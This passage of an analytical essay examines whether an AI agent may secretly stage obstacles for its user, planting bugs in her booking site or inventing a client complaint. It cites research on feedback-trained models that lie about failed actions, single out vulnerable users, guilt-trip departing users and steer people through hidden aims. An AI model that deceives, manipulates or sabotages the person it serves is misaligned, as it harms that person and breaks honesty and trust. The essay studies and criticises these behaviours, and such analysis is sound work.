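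*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues that is mainly about online technology, argues that someone can be fully autonomous and manipulated at the same time, so any loss of autonomy has to be shown by experiment. D fits that description quite well, because Lena decides for herself what to do about the bug and has good reasons for her decision.

Even if D isn't manipulation, the developer isn't excused. The main thing wrong with D is that Lena gave the agent access to her code and it broke the code. Similarly, a man who lets down his neighbour's tyres to make her walk may not have manipulated her, but he has still damaged her car. Lena's enjoyment of the repair affects only how much harm she suffered and, for Barnhill, whether to call the act "manipulation".

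In E, even Lena's reason to act is false. There is no client and no ruined weekend, so her guilt is misplaced and her apology goes to nobody. This is why E is easier to condemn than D under every account, although D may harm her more.

### "It was for her good"

The developer might answer that the agent was only trying to help. Written out, the defence is:

1. The obstacle left Lena better off.
2. The agent staged it in order to make her better off.
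3. Influence that aims to benefit someone, and does, is not manipulation.
4. So the agent did not manipulate her.

The first premise depends on what the secret bug is compared with. Happily hunting a bug may be a better way to spend an evening than watching television, but the agent could have openly set Lena the same bug in a copy of the site. If that would have done her nearly as much good, the secrecy added very little. The defence is also most convincing in hindsight, when applied to the evenings that went well.

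The second premise is hard to establish, even for someone who can read the agent's reasoning. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users, then read the reasoning one of them wrote before replying. That chatbot almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user's wellbeing, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect what actually produces the reply. So a line like "a struggle will be good for her" in the log of Lena's agent is weak evidence that training made the agent pursue her good.

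The third premise is false on most accounts of manipulation. The friends who posted the articles about calories meant well and succeeded, and Susser and colleagues still count them as manipulators. A benefit can justify an act without changing what kind of act it is, just as a lie told to spare someone's feelings is still a lie. The benefit could keep an act from being manipulation only on an account like Barnhill's, and even then the developer would have to argue that being deceived about one's own assistant is not typically against one's interests.

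The developer could make the weaker claim that the agent manipulated Lena but was right to. Some philosophers defend nudges that they admit are manipulative. Some cases are easy. If a friend pretends to have lost the car keys to stop a drunk man from driving home, hardly anyone would blame her for deceiving him, because the danger is serious, he won't listen, and she can tell him the truth in the morning.

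In Lena's case, by contrast, only an evening's practice is at stake, and she can say whether she wants it if the agent asks. The modest defence therefore requires a large benefit that she could not get openly, and nobody has shown one for C, D or E.

The agent also can't justify planting a bug in Lena's code on the grounds that the code will have accidental bugs anyway. Defenders of nudges sometimes make a similar argument, that a surgeon has to describe an operation by either its survival rate or its death rate, so choosing the more persuasive one can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a man on a crowded underground train, who can't avoid bumping into people but isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

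An agent with a good purpose can still treat Lena badly along the way. Alberts (2024) argues in *Designing Social Actors* that designers should judge an interactive system by how it treats a person, even when its intentions seem kind, and criticises the habit of regarding users as things to predict, steer and optimise. An agent that decides at seven o'clock that Lena needs a struggle and arranges one is steering her in this way.

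### Surprise parties, coaches and novelists

The best reply to the argument so far is that people stage things for one another all the time. Friends lie about a quiet dinner to set up a surprise party. A coach promises a runner that this is the last lap, then asks for one more. A novelist makes readers cry over an invented character. If all of this is acceptable, and much of it admirable, it seems priggish to object to a planted bug that Lena enjoys.

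The novelist is the easiest to distinguish. Readers know that the girl is invented, they chose the book, and they can close it. Carroll and colleagues mention a definition of manipulation so broad that, as its authors acknowledge, it might wrongly treat a story that plays on the emotions as harmful. Any sensible account has to avoid classing novels as manipulation. The email in E also uses an invented person with a moving complaint, but it arrives in Lena's inbox among real complaints from clients. She can't enjoy it as a story, and she may spend money in response.

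The coach deceives the runner about the laps, but she hired a coach to push her, she probably knows that coaches fib about laps, and the lie only makes her run one more. She didn't hire a coach to loosen her shoelaces before a race so that she could practise recovering from a fall. D is more like loosening her shoelaces, because the agent damages something Lena depends on when the result counts.

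The surprise party is the hardest of the three for a critic of D, since the guest of honour doesn't know about the plan and hasn't agreed to it. It is excusable partly because surprise parties are a familiar custom, the hosts are supposed to know whether she would hate one, and she loses at most a quiet evening. The deception also ends when she walks in and everyone tells her what they have been doing. If her friends had got her to the house by telling her that her mother had collapsed there, she might well not forgive them, even if the party was good.

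In Case D, the agent never tells Lena that it planted the bug. She fixes it at nine and goes to bed believing it was an accident. If the agent had planted the bug in a harmless copy of the site and told her everything at nine, it would have been much more like the friends who throw a surprise party. The remaining doubt would be whether she likes surprises, which the advance agreement in Case F tries to settle.

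### When the staging changes what Lena wants

Suppose Lena does find out, some months later, and is grateful. Her gratitude is weaker support for what the agent did if months of staged emergencies have given her a taste for emergencies, because it is then partly a product of the treatment it is supposed to justify.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts the problem in mathematical form. θ stands for a person's state of mind at a given time, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ stands for the scores she would give to events while in that state. The assistant's actions can change θ, so a developer who wants the assistant to maximise her total score has to decide whether to use the scores she would give at the start, at each moment, or at the end.

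Suppose that in June Lena scores a quiet evening at 0 and an evening spent on a planted bug at −3. After the first planted bug, she comes to like such evenings and scores each one at +2, while a quiet evening stays at 0. The agent plants a bug on ten evenings.

| Whose scores count | Ten planted bugs | Ten quiet evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Lena as she was in June | −30 | 0 |
| Lena as she is on each evening | −3 + 9 × 2 = 15 | 0 |
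| Lena as she is at the end | 20 | 0 |

A user's gratitude reflects her opinion after the assistant has influenced her. An assistant that maximises gratitude has, in the words of Carroll and colleagues, "carte blanche" to influence her, because her earlier opinion doesn't count. In their example, Alice asks an assistant to keep her away from unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, so it learns to soothe her worries about her health instead. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

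Relying on the top row instead would tie Lena to whatever she wanted in June, and people often have good reason to change their minds. It can also make someone miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original scores would push him into poetry and keep him there.

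We can't tell from the numbers alone which row to use. If we replaced the planted bugs with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the table would stay the same, but many people would now side with the bottom row. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that retelling an example, without changing its mathematics, can make objectionable influence seem desirable. The difference between the two stories must then lie outside the scores, plausibly in how the change came about. The child knows she is having piano lessons and can complain about them, whereas Lena doesn't know that anything is shaping her tastes.

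Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious test that doesn't require choosing a row. An assistant's policy is "unambiguously desirable" if the person would score it at least as high as having no assistant, in every state of mind she could reach. The planted bugs fail because June's Lena scores them at −30, compared with 0 for no assistant. Exercises she asked for would pass if no later Lena regretted them. The test is so strict that in some of their examples only an assistant that does nothing can pass.

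The test is also too lenient for engineered challenges, because the agent in C could pass it while lying to Lena. Without an assistant, she would have had to find the double-booking bug alone, so the agent may leave her no worse off than if she had none.

Lena's later gratitude is still good evidence that she is satisfied now, and it supports the staging more strongly if her standards haven't changed. If she dislikes emergencies as much as ever and still thinks that one of them taught her something worth the trouble, the agent hasn't produced her approval by changing her tastes. But even if she read a complete log of what the agent did and thought it over for a week, she could still be judging with preferences that the agent gave her.

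### What systems learn when users' reactions are the reward

Training can produce a manipulative assistant even if nobody intends it. The evidence comes from assistants that flatter users, lie to them, give them bad advice or try to keep them from leaving. No experiment has tested staged hardship directly.

In 2024 experiments, Williams and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and trained it over repeated rounds to give replies that users liked. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error, and users tended to give bad feedback when they heard about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to discourage users from travelling, for example by asking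 whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped lying about bookings, but it more often discouraged people from travelling, which is harder to detect. In a therapy-like setting, the researchers set up only 2% of the users to reward the model for encouraging destructive behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage that behaviour in them, while it behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly showed little change. Harmful behaviour also emerged in a family of larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

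These results are as much evidence against agents learning to stage obstacles as for it. The simulated travellers disliked hearing about trouble, so the model hid it. An agent trained in the same way would be more likely to tell Lena that a broken site works than to break a working one. Staging obstacles would increase the agent's reward only with users who respond well to the struggle or the rescue. The 2% result suggests that an agent could learn to plant bugs for those few users alone, and a developer who looked at averages would miss it. This extrapolates from simulated conversations of one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, the training became too unstable to increase the harm much, so they did not show that a model learns a scheme as long as the one in D.

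Products on the market already use some of these tactics. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations with each of six popular apps, and two of the researchers classified the replies to its farewells. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, claimed to need the user, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which is built for wellbeing and run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

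The audit doesn't establish whether the five companies designed these replies, produced them by rewarding engagement during training, or got them because the models imitate human drama. Flourish shows that a companion app can do without them.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages. After the polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the companion said it had one more thing to say before they left, they sent 3.60 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics also kept people longer than the polite farewell did, but by smaller amounts.

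Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five replies. Enjoyment explained neither effect. In a sample of the conversations that continued, about three quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave. The tactics therefore raised engagement without pleasing people much, and a later experiment found that they also made people more inclined to give up the app. They also fit poorly with the hidden-influence account, because at least one was overt: the chatbot grabs someone's arm and says "No, you're not going," to which one participant replied, "Are you threatening me?"

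The closest thing to Case E in an actual product comes from *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, for which Hiniker, Chen and colleagues interviewed people who consider themselves to be in a romantic relationship with an AI. Some said their chatbots picked fights by accusing them of not really loving the chatbot or of being interested in someone else. One explained that an argument quickly uses up the free messages, "and then you have to pay." Hiniker and colleagues call this "baiting users". The interviews can't establish how common these quarrels are, or whether the developers or the training favoured them for their effect.

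The best evidence on whether people would notice comes from an experiment on advice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with friends. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One agent was neutral, a second had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim and a list of psychological tactics to use.

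| | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a harmful option, money | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Moved to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the agent helpful, money | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the agent helpful, emotional problems | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for money (35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the hidden aim), but the figures in the results are probably right because they add up correctly with the other outcomes. An agent with only a hidden aim moved about as many people as one that also had a list of tactics.

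Sabour and colleagues instructed their agents to manipulate, so the experiment shows how easily people are manipulated but doesn't show that AI systems start doing this without instructions. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money. Later work supports this finding for everyday advice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a study in which agents with hidden incentives produced measurable short-term changes in users' beliefs.

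The helpfulness ratings are the most troubling result for anyone who plans to judge staged obstacles by user satisfaction. When the problem was emotional, people rated the agent with the hidden aim almost exactly as helpful as the neutral one, and only 8.1% of them mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive. Lena might likewise rate an agent highly even if it had spent the evening working against her.

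## What happens when people are told

Few people in Sabour's experiment noticed that an agent had a hidden aim, so a developer could probably keep a staged obstacle secret for quite a while. The usual reason for secrecy is that an announced challenge wouldn't work. If Lena knew that her agent had planted the bug in her booking site, she might just tell it to remove the bug.

Xue and colleagues made secrecy a requirement of the system that adjusts difficulty in EA's puzzle game. EA could have made a level easier by lowering its goal, but a player who had just failed would see the lower goal on her next attempt. The researchers argue that this would undermine her sense of accomplishment even if she won, so EA changed the starting layout. The researchers also write that players should not feel "coddled or abused". They offer no evidence for either claim, and their trial had no group of players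 who knew about the system.

The claim about accomplishment is still plausible. *Player Performance, Satisfaction, and Video Game Enjoyment* draws on attribution theory, which concerns how people explain their successes and failures. According to the theory, people take no pride in a very easy task because it gives them no chance to show skill. A player who learns that the game made her last level easier may decide that she won for that reason. *Target Assistance for Subtly Balancing Competitive Play* (Bateman, Mandryk and colleagues, 2011) adds that in competitive games, the traditional ways of evening out differences in skill can be too obvious and can change the nature of the game.

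But this argument supports hiding help, and the agent in Case D hinders Lena. If she learns that it planted the bug, she has no reason to think that finding it took less skill, unless she also learns that the agent picked an easy one. She would stop believing that the repair was necessary, and secrecy helps only if that belief makes her try harder or enjoy the result more.

Seeing a game adjust its difficulty is also different from knowing that it does. *Human-Computer Interaction with Adaptable & Adaptive Motion-based Games for Health* (2020) describes "rubber banding", in which automatic corrections make the difficulty swing noticeably around the best setting. Players can find this annoying or even unfair, and the usual example is the Mario Kart racing games. A game could avoid such swings and still explain on its first screen that it adapts to the player. EA's lowered goal would be visible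 to her, and she might mind it much more than a sentence she read before starting.

### Players who knew about the timer

Denisova and Cairns (2019), in *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games*, tested the effect of such a sentence. In their first experiment, 120 people played a shooting game in which they had 90 seconds to score as many points as possible. For half of them, the clock slowed down when they were doing badly and sped up when they were doing well, but too slightly for anyone to notice. A third of the players heard nothing about the timer, a third heard only that it adapted to their performance, and a third got a full explanation. The researchers assigned these conditions regardless of which timer a player had, so half the people who heard about an adaptive timer were playing with an ordinary one.

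Everyone then filled in an immersion questionnaire, which asked how involved they were, how far they lost track of their surroundings, and how challenged and in control they felt. Players who knew more about the adaptation were more immersed in the adaptive game, the opposite of what Denisova and Cairns expected.

A second experiment used a longer game, in which a girl collects sweets while monsters chase her. The adaptive version made the next level harder if the player had collected most of the sweets, and easier if she had collected only the minimum or had died. The 60 participants played for ten minutes and filled in the questionnaire, then did both again. This time the researchers gave them either some information about the adaptation or none.

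| | Zombie toys | Sweets and monsters |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 120 | 60 |
| Length of play | 90 seconds | Two sessions of 10 minutes |
| Effect of the adaptation on immersion (partial eta squared) | 0.164 | 0.160 |
| Effect of the information on immersion (partial eta squared) | 0.082 | 0.146 |
| Interaction between the two | None detected (p = 0.879) | None detected (p = 0.18) |

Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in scores that a factor explains, after setting aside what other factors explain. In the zombie game, the adaptive timer accounted for about 16% of the variation in immersion and the information for about 8%. Neither experiment found an interaction, which would have meant that the adaptation worked better or worse for players who knew about it. The information also had no detectable effect on how challenging the zombie game felt (p = 0.971). This is the closest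 these results come to testing whether knowing about a challenge weakens it.

Denisova and Cairns conclude that players were more immersed even when the adaptation they had been told about did not exist. This is a placebo effect, which the same researchers had also found in earlier work. However, the conclusion depends on the absence of an interaction, and the first experiment, with 20 people in each of its six groups, could have missed a modest one.

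Some players tried to exploit the timer by playing in a way that would give them more time. Those who knew only that the timer adapted scored 408 points on average, against 336 for those who knew nothing. Denisova and Cairns suggest that knowing about the timer made the game more absorbing by making players more curious and so more mentally involved, and they report that this happened in both experiments. The evidence from the second experiment is weaker than it looks, because the p-value printed for mental involvement (0.008) doesn't match the test statistic beside it, which would give about 0.08.

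The researchers also expected the effect of the information to wear off as people played, but they saw no sign of this after 20 minutes.

These were short games that people played alone, and the players who were told about the adaptation heard before they started. The news was also fairly pleasant, since nobody learned that the game had made a level harder to keep them playing, or that a slow clock had helped them to a win they were proud of. The questionnaire also measured immersion, which may differ from satisfaction. Denisova and Cairns suggest that players accept adaptation in an ordinary game as a fair way to give them a good time, but might find it "sneaky" in a game meant to change their behaviour. A bug planted to improve Lena's programming is closer to the game meant to change behaviour.

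Knowing about an adjustment may matter more when people play against each other, because helping one player puts another at a disadvantage. Several people in the second experiment said they liked adaptation in single-player games but had reservations about it in multiplayer ones. Denisova and Cairns also note that experienced players can see help given to a rival as an unfair advantage, as in Mario Kart.

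*Dynamic difficulty adjustment in single-player games*, a master's thesis from Aalto University, found that players who knew about the adjustment beforehand rated the game 15% more challenging than players who didn't. The argument for secrecy predicts the opposite, but the thesis is not strong evidence.

Lusty (2026), in *When should assistance in Games be emphasised?*, compared three versions of a jumping game: one with no help, one with hidden help, such as a split second's grace for jumping after running off a ledge, and one that added visible aids. Lusty prefers hidden help because the visible aids divided players. Some felt more capable, while others complained that the game did everything for them. But average fun was 6.0 out of 10 with hidden help, the same as with none, and 6.6 with visible help. The visible version also had new aids, including a safety net and a landing marker, so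 the study can't separate the effect of seeing help from the effect of getting more of it. Still, Lusty recommends letting players see and switch off any help that greatly changes the difficulty or the consequences of failing. By that standard, a bug planted on a live booking site would also need to be visible.

### Choosing the difficulty

Players can know that a game adjusts its difficulty and still have no control over it. *How to Present Game Difficulty Choices?* (Smeddinck, Mandryk and colleagues, 2016) compared three ways of setting difficulty: a menu of levels, a choice built into the game world, and automatic adjustment with no choice. In the first study, 40 people played one-minute rounds in which they flapped a bird upwards, and the built-in choice was the size of a jetpack boost at take-off. In the second, 18 people played *fl0w*, in which a small creature eats other creatures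 and can move down to harder layers or up to easier ones.

| Average rating out of 5 | Built-in choice | Menu | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, bird game | 3.07 | 2.90 | 2.68 |
| Enjoyment, bird game | 3.34 | 3.38 | 3.30 |
| Autonomy, *fl0w* | 3.06 | 3.17 | 2.84 |
| Enjoyment, *fl0w* | 3.67 | 3.82 | 3.64 |

In each study, players felt significantly less autonomy with automatic adjustment than with one of the two kinds of choice. Enjoyment and immersion did not differ significantly, though with groups this small, minor differences could go undetected. In interviews after the bird game, three in four people said they liked being able to change the settings. Of those who commented on the idea of automatic adjustment, nine were positive and six were negative.

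If an assistant works the same way, Lena could lose some control over her evening without enjoying it any less. A developer who asked her only whether she was satisfied would never learn of the loss. The ratings also give no reason to keep the difficulty secret, since the players who chose it knew about it and enjoyed themselves at least as much as those who didn't choose.

### What hidden adjustment does to confidence

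Telling people that difficulty is being adjusted for them might take away one benefit, a boost to their confidence. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Impact on Players' Confidence* (Constant and Levieux, 2019) used three games that tested logic, movement and perception. Players bet on their own success, so the researchers could compare how well players expected to do with how well they did. The games set the difficulty either at random or with an adaptive algorithm, and the adaptive algorithm could make players highly overconfident. Constant and Levieux suggest that this boost may be part of why people enjoy adaptive games.

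Players may not need much encouragement to underestimate difficulty. Constant (2017), in *From Objective to Subjective Difficulty Evaluation in Video Games*, used bets in three games of the same types and found that people strongly underestimate high difficulty. Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *Adaptation in Digital Games*, warned that adaptation might give players a "watered down" experience instead of a true sense of challenge.

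False confidence does little harm in a betting game, but Lena makes business decisions based on how good she thinks she is. Suppose her agent spends the winter planting bugs that it expects her to find, and she finds nearly all of them. In March another guesthouse asks her to build a payments system for a fixed price, and she accepts because she hasn't come across a bug she couldn't fix. If she had known that the agent was choosing bugs within her ability, she could have given her record less weight, though she might have enjoyed the winter slightly less. Nobody has tested whether telling people this corrects their confidence, but if part of Lena's pleasure comes from overestimating her ability, preserving that pleasure is a poor reason not to tell her.

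### Four things the agent could disclose

An assistant that stages obstacles could disclose four different things, and whether disclosure spoils Case D depends on which of them Lena hears.

| What the agent discloses | What it might tell Lena | Does it spoil Case D? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it stages obstacles | "I sometimes plant bugs for you to find." | Probably not | Favourable, but from games |
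| How it does so | "I only change files you edited this week." | It can, if it gives clues | Favourable, but from games |
| That this obstacle is staged | "I planted tonight's bug." | It ends the emergency but leaves the puzzle | None that is direct |
| That a past obstacle was staged | "I planted last night's bug." | No, because she has already fixed it | One student thesis |

The experiments mostly concern the top two rows. If Lena knows only that the agent sometimes plants bugs, she still has to find tonight's bug, and she can't be sure that it isn't real. How seriously she takes it should depend on how often the agent plants them. If it plants one bug for every nine that arise by accident, each bug is 90% likely to be genuine, and she would be rash to ignore it. If it plants half of them, she has good reason to wait and see whether the agent removes the bug, but sooner or later a genuine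 one will double-book her guests while she waits. A general notice therefore works only if staged bugs are rare or she can tell that a fault is harmless.

If people become more absorbed merely because they expect a system to adapt to them, as the placebo result suggests, Lena's agent might get some of the benefit by promising surprises and never planting any. It would still be deceiving her, now about whether there are any surprises, but her site would work.

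Explaining how the agent works is more likely to spoil the puzzle. The players who understood the timer tried to use it, and Lena would use what she knew too. If she knows the agent only changes files she edited that week, she can compare each of those files with its previous version, which might take five minutes and teach her very little. But the agent could, without helping her find the bug, tell her the rules that limit what she can lose. It could say that it never touches the live site, removes any bug she hasn't found by ten o'clock, and stops when she asks.

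If the agent tells her that it planted tonight's bug, Case D no longer applies, because it depends on her not knowing. If the bug is on the live site, she would presumably demand that the agent fix it immediately. If it is on a practice copy, she would have an exercise as in Case A, which she might find dull or happily spend the evening on. Han and Martelaro's design students revised their ideas in response to objections they knew an AI had generated. But objections differ from planted faults, because a good objection is worth answering whoever raises it.

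Researchers could test this with people who had agreed to join a debugging study and knew it might mislead them. Everyone would get the same practice site with the same fault. The researchers would tell some people that the fault was accidental, some that the site contained a few planted faults, and some that the researchers had planted this one. They would record how long people kept trying, how much they enjoyed it and whether they could find a similar fault a week later. If people who believed the fault was accidental did no better on any of these measures than people who knew the truth, a developer would have no educational reason to keep Case D secret.

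### Finding out afterwards

Telling Lena about a past obstacle is called debriefing, if the agent also explains why it staged the obstacle. Debriefing can't reduce the effort she has already made, so the main objection left is EA's concern about accomplishment. The only figure on this comes from the Aalto thesis, in which 22.6% of competitive players felt that their achievement had diminished when they learned after the game that it had adjusted its difficulty. That is a lot of people to disappoint, and they had only been playing a game. Lena might be more disappointed than they were, because she believed that her guests depended on her, or less, because the agent had made her task harder rather than easier.

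Debriefing creates another problem for a developer who wants to keep using secret obstacles. Once the agent admits that it planted last night's bug, Lena has reason to suspect that it planted any later one. From then on, the agent needs her to agree to the obstacles or forget that it plants them.

A developer might prefer never to tell users that the assistant creates some of their difficulties. Denisova and Cairns cite other researchers' view that a benevolent deception can improve an experience as long as the user doesn't know about it. They also expect players to think less of a game once they realise it raised false expectations. Lusty similarly suggests that players who discover hidden help may feel betrayed. Neither study measured how discovery affects trust. Call of Duty players have refused to believe denials about matchmaking, but many were suspicious long before they learned of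 Activision's undisclosed experiment, so their distrust may have other causes.

Without experiments, we can still work out some of the damage from Lena's position. Suppose she finds out in June, from an old log, that her agent planted a bug in February. She has met about 20 faults since then and can't tell which were real. She also has to wonder about the evenings when the agent claimed it couldn't find the problem, as in Case C, and about any angry client she never met in person. She would have far fewer doubts if the agent had told her at nine o'clock that February evening, because she would have learned about only one bug and seen that the agent owns up.

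The value of that second lesson can be calculated. Suppose a new fault appears in July, and Lena thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent planted it. She asks the agent, and it denies doing so. An innocent agent would always deny it, so the denial's weight as evidence depends on how often a guilty one would too.

| If the agent had planted the bug, how often would it admit it? | Chance that it planted the bug, after it denies it |
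|---|---|
| Never | 20% |
| Half the time | 11% |
| 95% of the time | About 1% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If Lena thinks the agent would never confess, she learns nothing from its denial and has to check the code history herself or hire someone to. But if it has told her about every bug it planted, she can believe its denial and start looking for the fault. An agent that discloses its staged obstacles only when she catches it would not earn this trust, because each confession would reveal another bug it had meant to hide.

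## Consent, developers' rules and the law

Lena would have had fewer doubts about her agent in June if she had agreed beforehand to an occasional planted bug. But consent has to be informed, and describing a surprise in advance spoils it. If the agent tells her at seven o'clock that it is about to break the date check in her booking form, she can consent, but the bug won't surprise her. If it doesn't tell her, she hasn't agreed to that bug.

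People often avoid this problem by agreeing to a kind of treatment without knowing the instances. A poker player accepts that she may lose money on cards she hasn't seen. Her agreement is informed because she knows the rules and the most she can lose. Standing consent to staged obstacles could work the same way. Lena would have to know everything about the scheme that might lead her to refuse it, and the agent could withhold only when and where a fault will appear. If some fact about tonight's bug would have made her refuse the whole scheme, she hasn't consented to that bug.

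Case F does badly on this test. Some weeks ago Lena agreed that the agent might surprise her with problems now and then. She may have pictured a puzzle over coffee, but probably not two families arriving for one room, and most people in her position would have said no if the agent had mentioned that. F is therefore closer to D than her agreement suggests. Broader wording wouldn't help the developer, because a clause that permits anything the agent expects to benefit Lena would give her even less idea of the worst that can happen.

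### Practices that already allow surprises

The American Psychological Association's ethics code lets psychologists deceive research participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive participants about anything reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as is feasible and let participants withdraw their data.

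US federal research rules allow something very close to standing consent. They exempt some "benign" behavioural experiments on adults from most requirements. An experiment that deceives participants qualifies only if they agreed beforehand to be unaware of its nature or purposes, or misled about them. To count as benign, it must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect, and the researcher must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The rules don't cover consumer products, but they are a useful guide. By their standard, a fault in Lena's site could be benign only if it were in a practice copy.

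The psychologists' other conditions are harder for a developer to meet. The developer would have to show that an open exercise doesn't work as well, and nobody has run an experiment that could test this. Research on human subjects also usually goes before a committee with no stake in the result, but nobody independent reviews what Lena's agent plans for her evening. A committee couldn't review every bug, but it could review the kinds of bug, the limits and the records.

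Live role-players put themselves through much more distress than most psychologists would dare to cause. Montola (2010), in *The Positive Negative Experience in Extreme Role-Playing*, studied players of two short, bleak games, one of them about a gang rape. Players found the experience very unpleasant but valued it. They had volunteered and knew what the games involved, so, like the reviewers who praised Elden Ring, they can't tell us how other people would react. But their responses show that some adults can knowingly choose adversity and be glad of it.

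Organisers of intense role-play commonly brief players beforehand and talk with them afterwards, which some call aftercare. In the Nordic tradition they also teach stop words. Players say "cut" to halt the scene at once and "brake" to ask the others to ease off. These words work because the player knows she is in a scene. Lena in Case F thinks the fault in her booking form is real, so it wouldn't occur to her to use a stop word. To protect her, the assistant has to stop when she says what a person with a real bug would say, such as "just fix it".

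Advance directives raise the different problem of how far an earlier decision can bind a later self. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets an adult refuse a medical treatment in advance. The refusal takes effect only when she can no longer decide for herself, and until then she can withdraw it. It also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances have arisen that she did not anticipate and that would have affected her decision.

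Lena can decide for herself all evening, so by analogy she can cancel the permission she gave the agent some weeks ago, and that agreement doesn't override what she decides tonight. The rule about unforeseen circumstances would matter too, so the agent should ask again if her busiest weekend of the year has arrived since she agreed.

Lena might still want to bind herself, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas. Dutch law lets people with a recurring mental disorder arrange in advance for treatment that they expect to resist when they fall ill, on the grounds that the illness will affect their judgement. A tired programmer who wants to go to bed has no such impairment. Lena could reasonably tell the agent to make her wait ten minutes for the answer to a practice exercise, however much she begs, but she would be unwise to give up her right to end the exercise.

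### Consent, context and framing

The proposal for antagonistic AI by Cai and colleagues groups its safeguards under consent, context and framing. Consent means that the user opts in after as thorough a briefing as possible and can leave at any moment through an emergency stop. Cai and colleagues suspect that the benefits may depend on the user's control, as they do in psychodrama, a form of therapy in which patients agree to have others act out their situations. If so, the emergency stop would contribute to those benefits as well as limit the harm.

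Context covers the user's mood, her general disposition and what else is going on in her life, so a challenge that helps her one day may hurt her the next. Several teams in the workshop wanted to measure readiness automatically, one of them with neurotechnology, but Cai and colleagues judge that such data do not yet adequately measure what a person feels. They recommend that designers also let people report whether they are in a fit state. Lena's agent can do this without revealing its plans by asking her every Monday which evenings are free for surprises, including in weeks when it plans none.

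Framing means giving the user a reason for the antagonism, or a story to put it in. This could make a version of Case E acceptable. Suppose Lena wants practice with angry clients, and the agent plays one in a window labelled as a rehearsal. She can still feel her face get hot, but she won't issue a real refund. Framing does much less for Case D, because labelling a planted bug turns it into an ordinary exercise.

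Cai and colleagues also recommend that a system stay within what the user has consented to. Someone who asks for harsh criticism of her ideas has not consented to attacks on her identity. By the same reasoning, Lena's consent to faults in code doesn't cover invented people. They tell designers to try their own systems first and to pass on warnings from earlier users. A developer considering an agent like the one in Case D could first try it on his own payroll.

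Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the safeguards have limits. A user who has been fully briefed and can quit at any time may still be harmed psychologically, so workshop participants proposed debriefings for the longer and more immersive systems. The design space also includes experiences that are hard to reconcile with the safeguards, such as those that open with strong antagonism and no introduction, or end on a cliff-hanger with no debriefing. A designer who followed the recommendations would have to give up most of these.

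### Terms for a staged obstacle

Together, these practices suggest what a usable agreement between Lena and her agent would contain.

| Term | What Lena might agree to | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of obstacle | Faults in code, and never messages from invented people | The agent could treat Case E as one more "problem" |
| Limit on loss | Working copy only, at most two hours a week | She doesn't know the worst that can happen |
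| Duration | Six weeks | She forgets that she ever agreed |
| Excluded areas | Payments, clients, health, family | A fault could spread into the rest of her life |
| Stop | Any request to stop, or simply to fix the fault | She can't leave a game she doesn't know she is in |
| Debriefing | The same evening, with what the agent did and why | She can't tell real faults from staged ones |
| Renewal | The scheme ends unless she restarts it after reading the log | Her silence turns into permission |

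Limiting planted faults to a working copy doesn't have to spoil the surprise. Programmers usually change a copy of a site and publish it once it works. A fault in that copy can catch Lena off guard just as a real one would, but the agent has to remove it before the copy is published.

The agreement needs an end date as well as a weekly limit, because small losses add up. One bug a week that takes up to two hours of Lena's time could use 104 hours in a year, more than two and a half working weeks. An end date also partly addresses the worry that the agent will change what she wants. If the scheme lapses by default and she has a few ordinary weeks before deciding whether to renew it, she will be judging it some time after the last emergency.

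### Stopping, children, crises and other people

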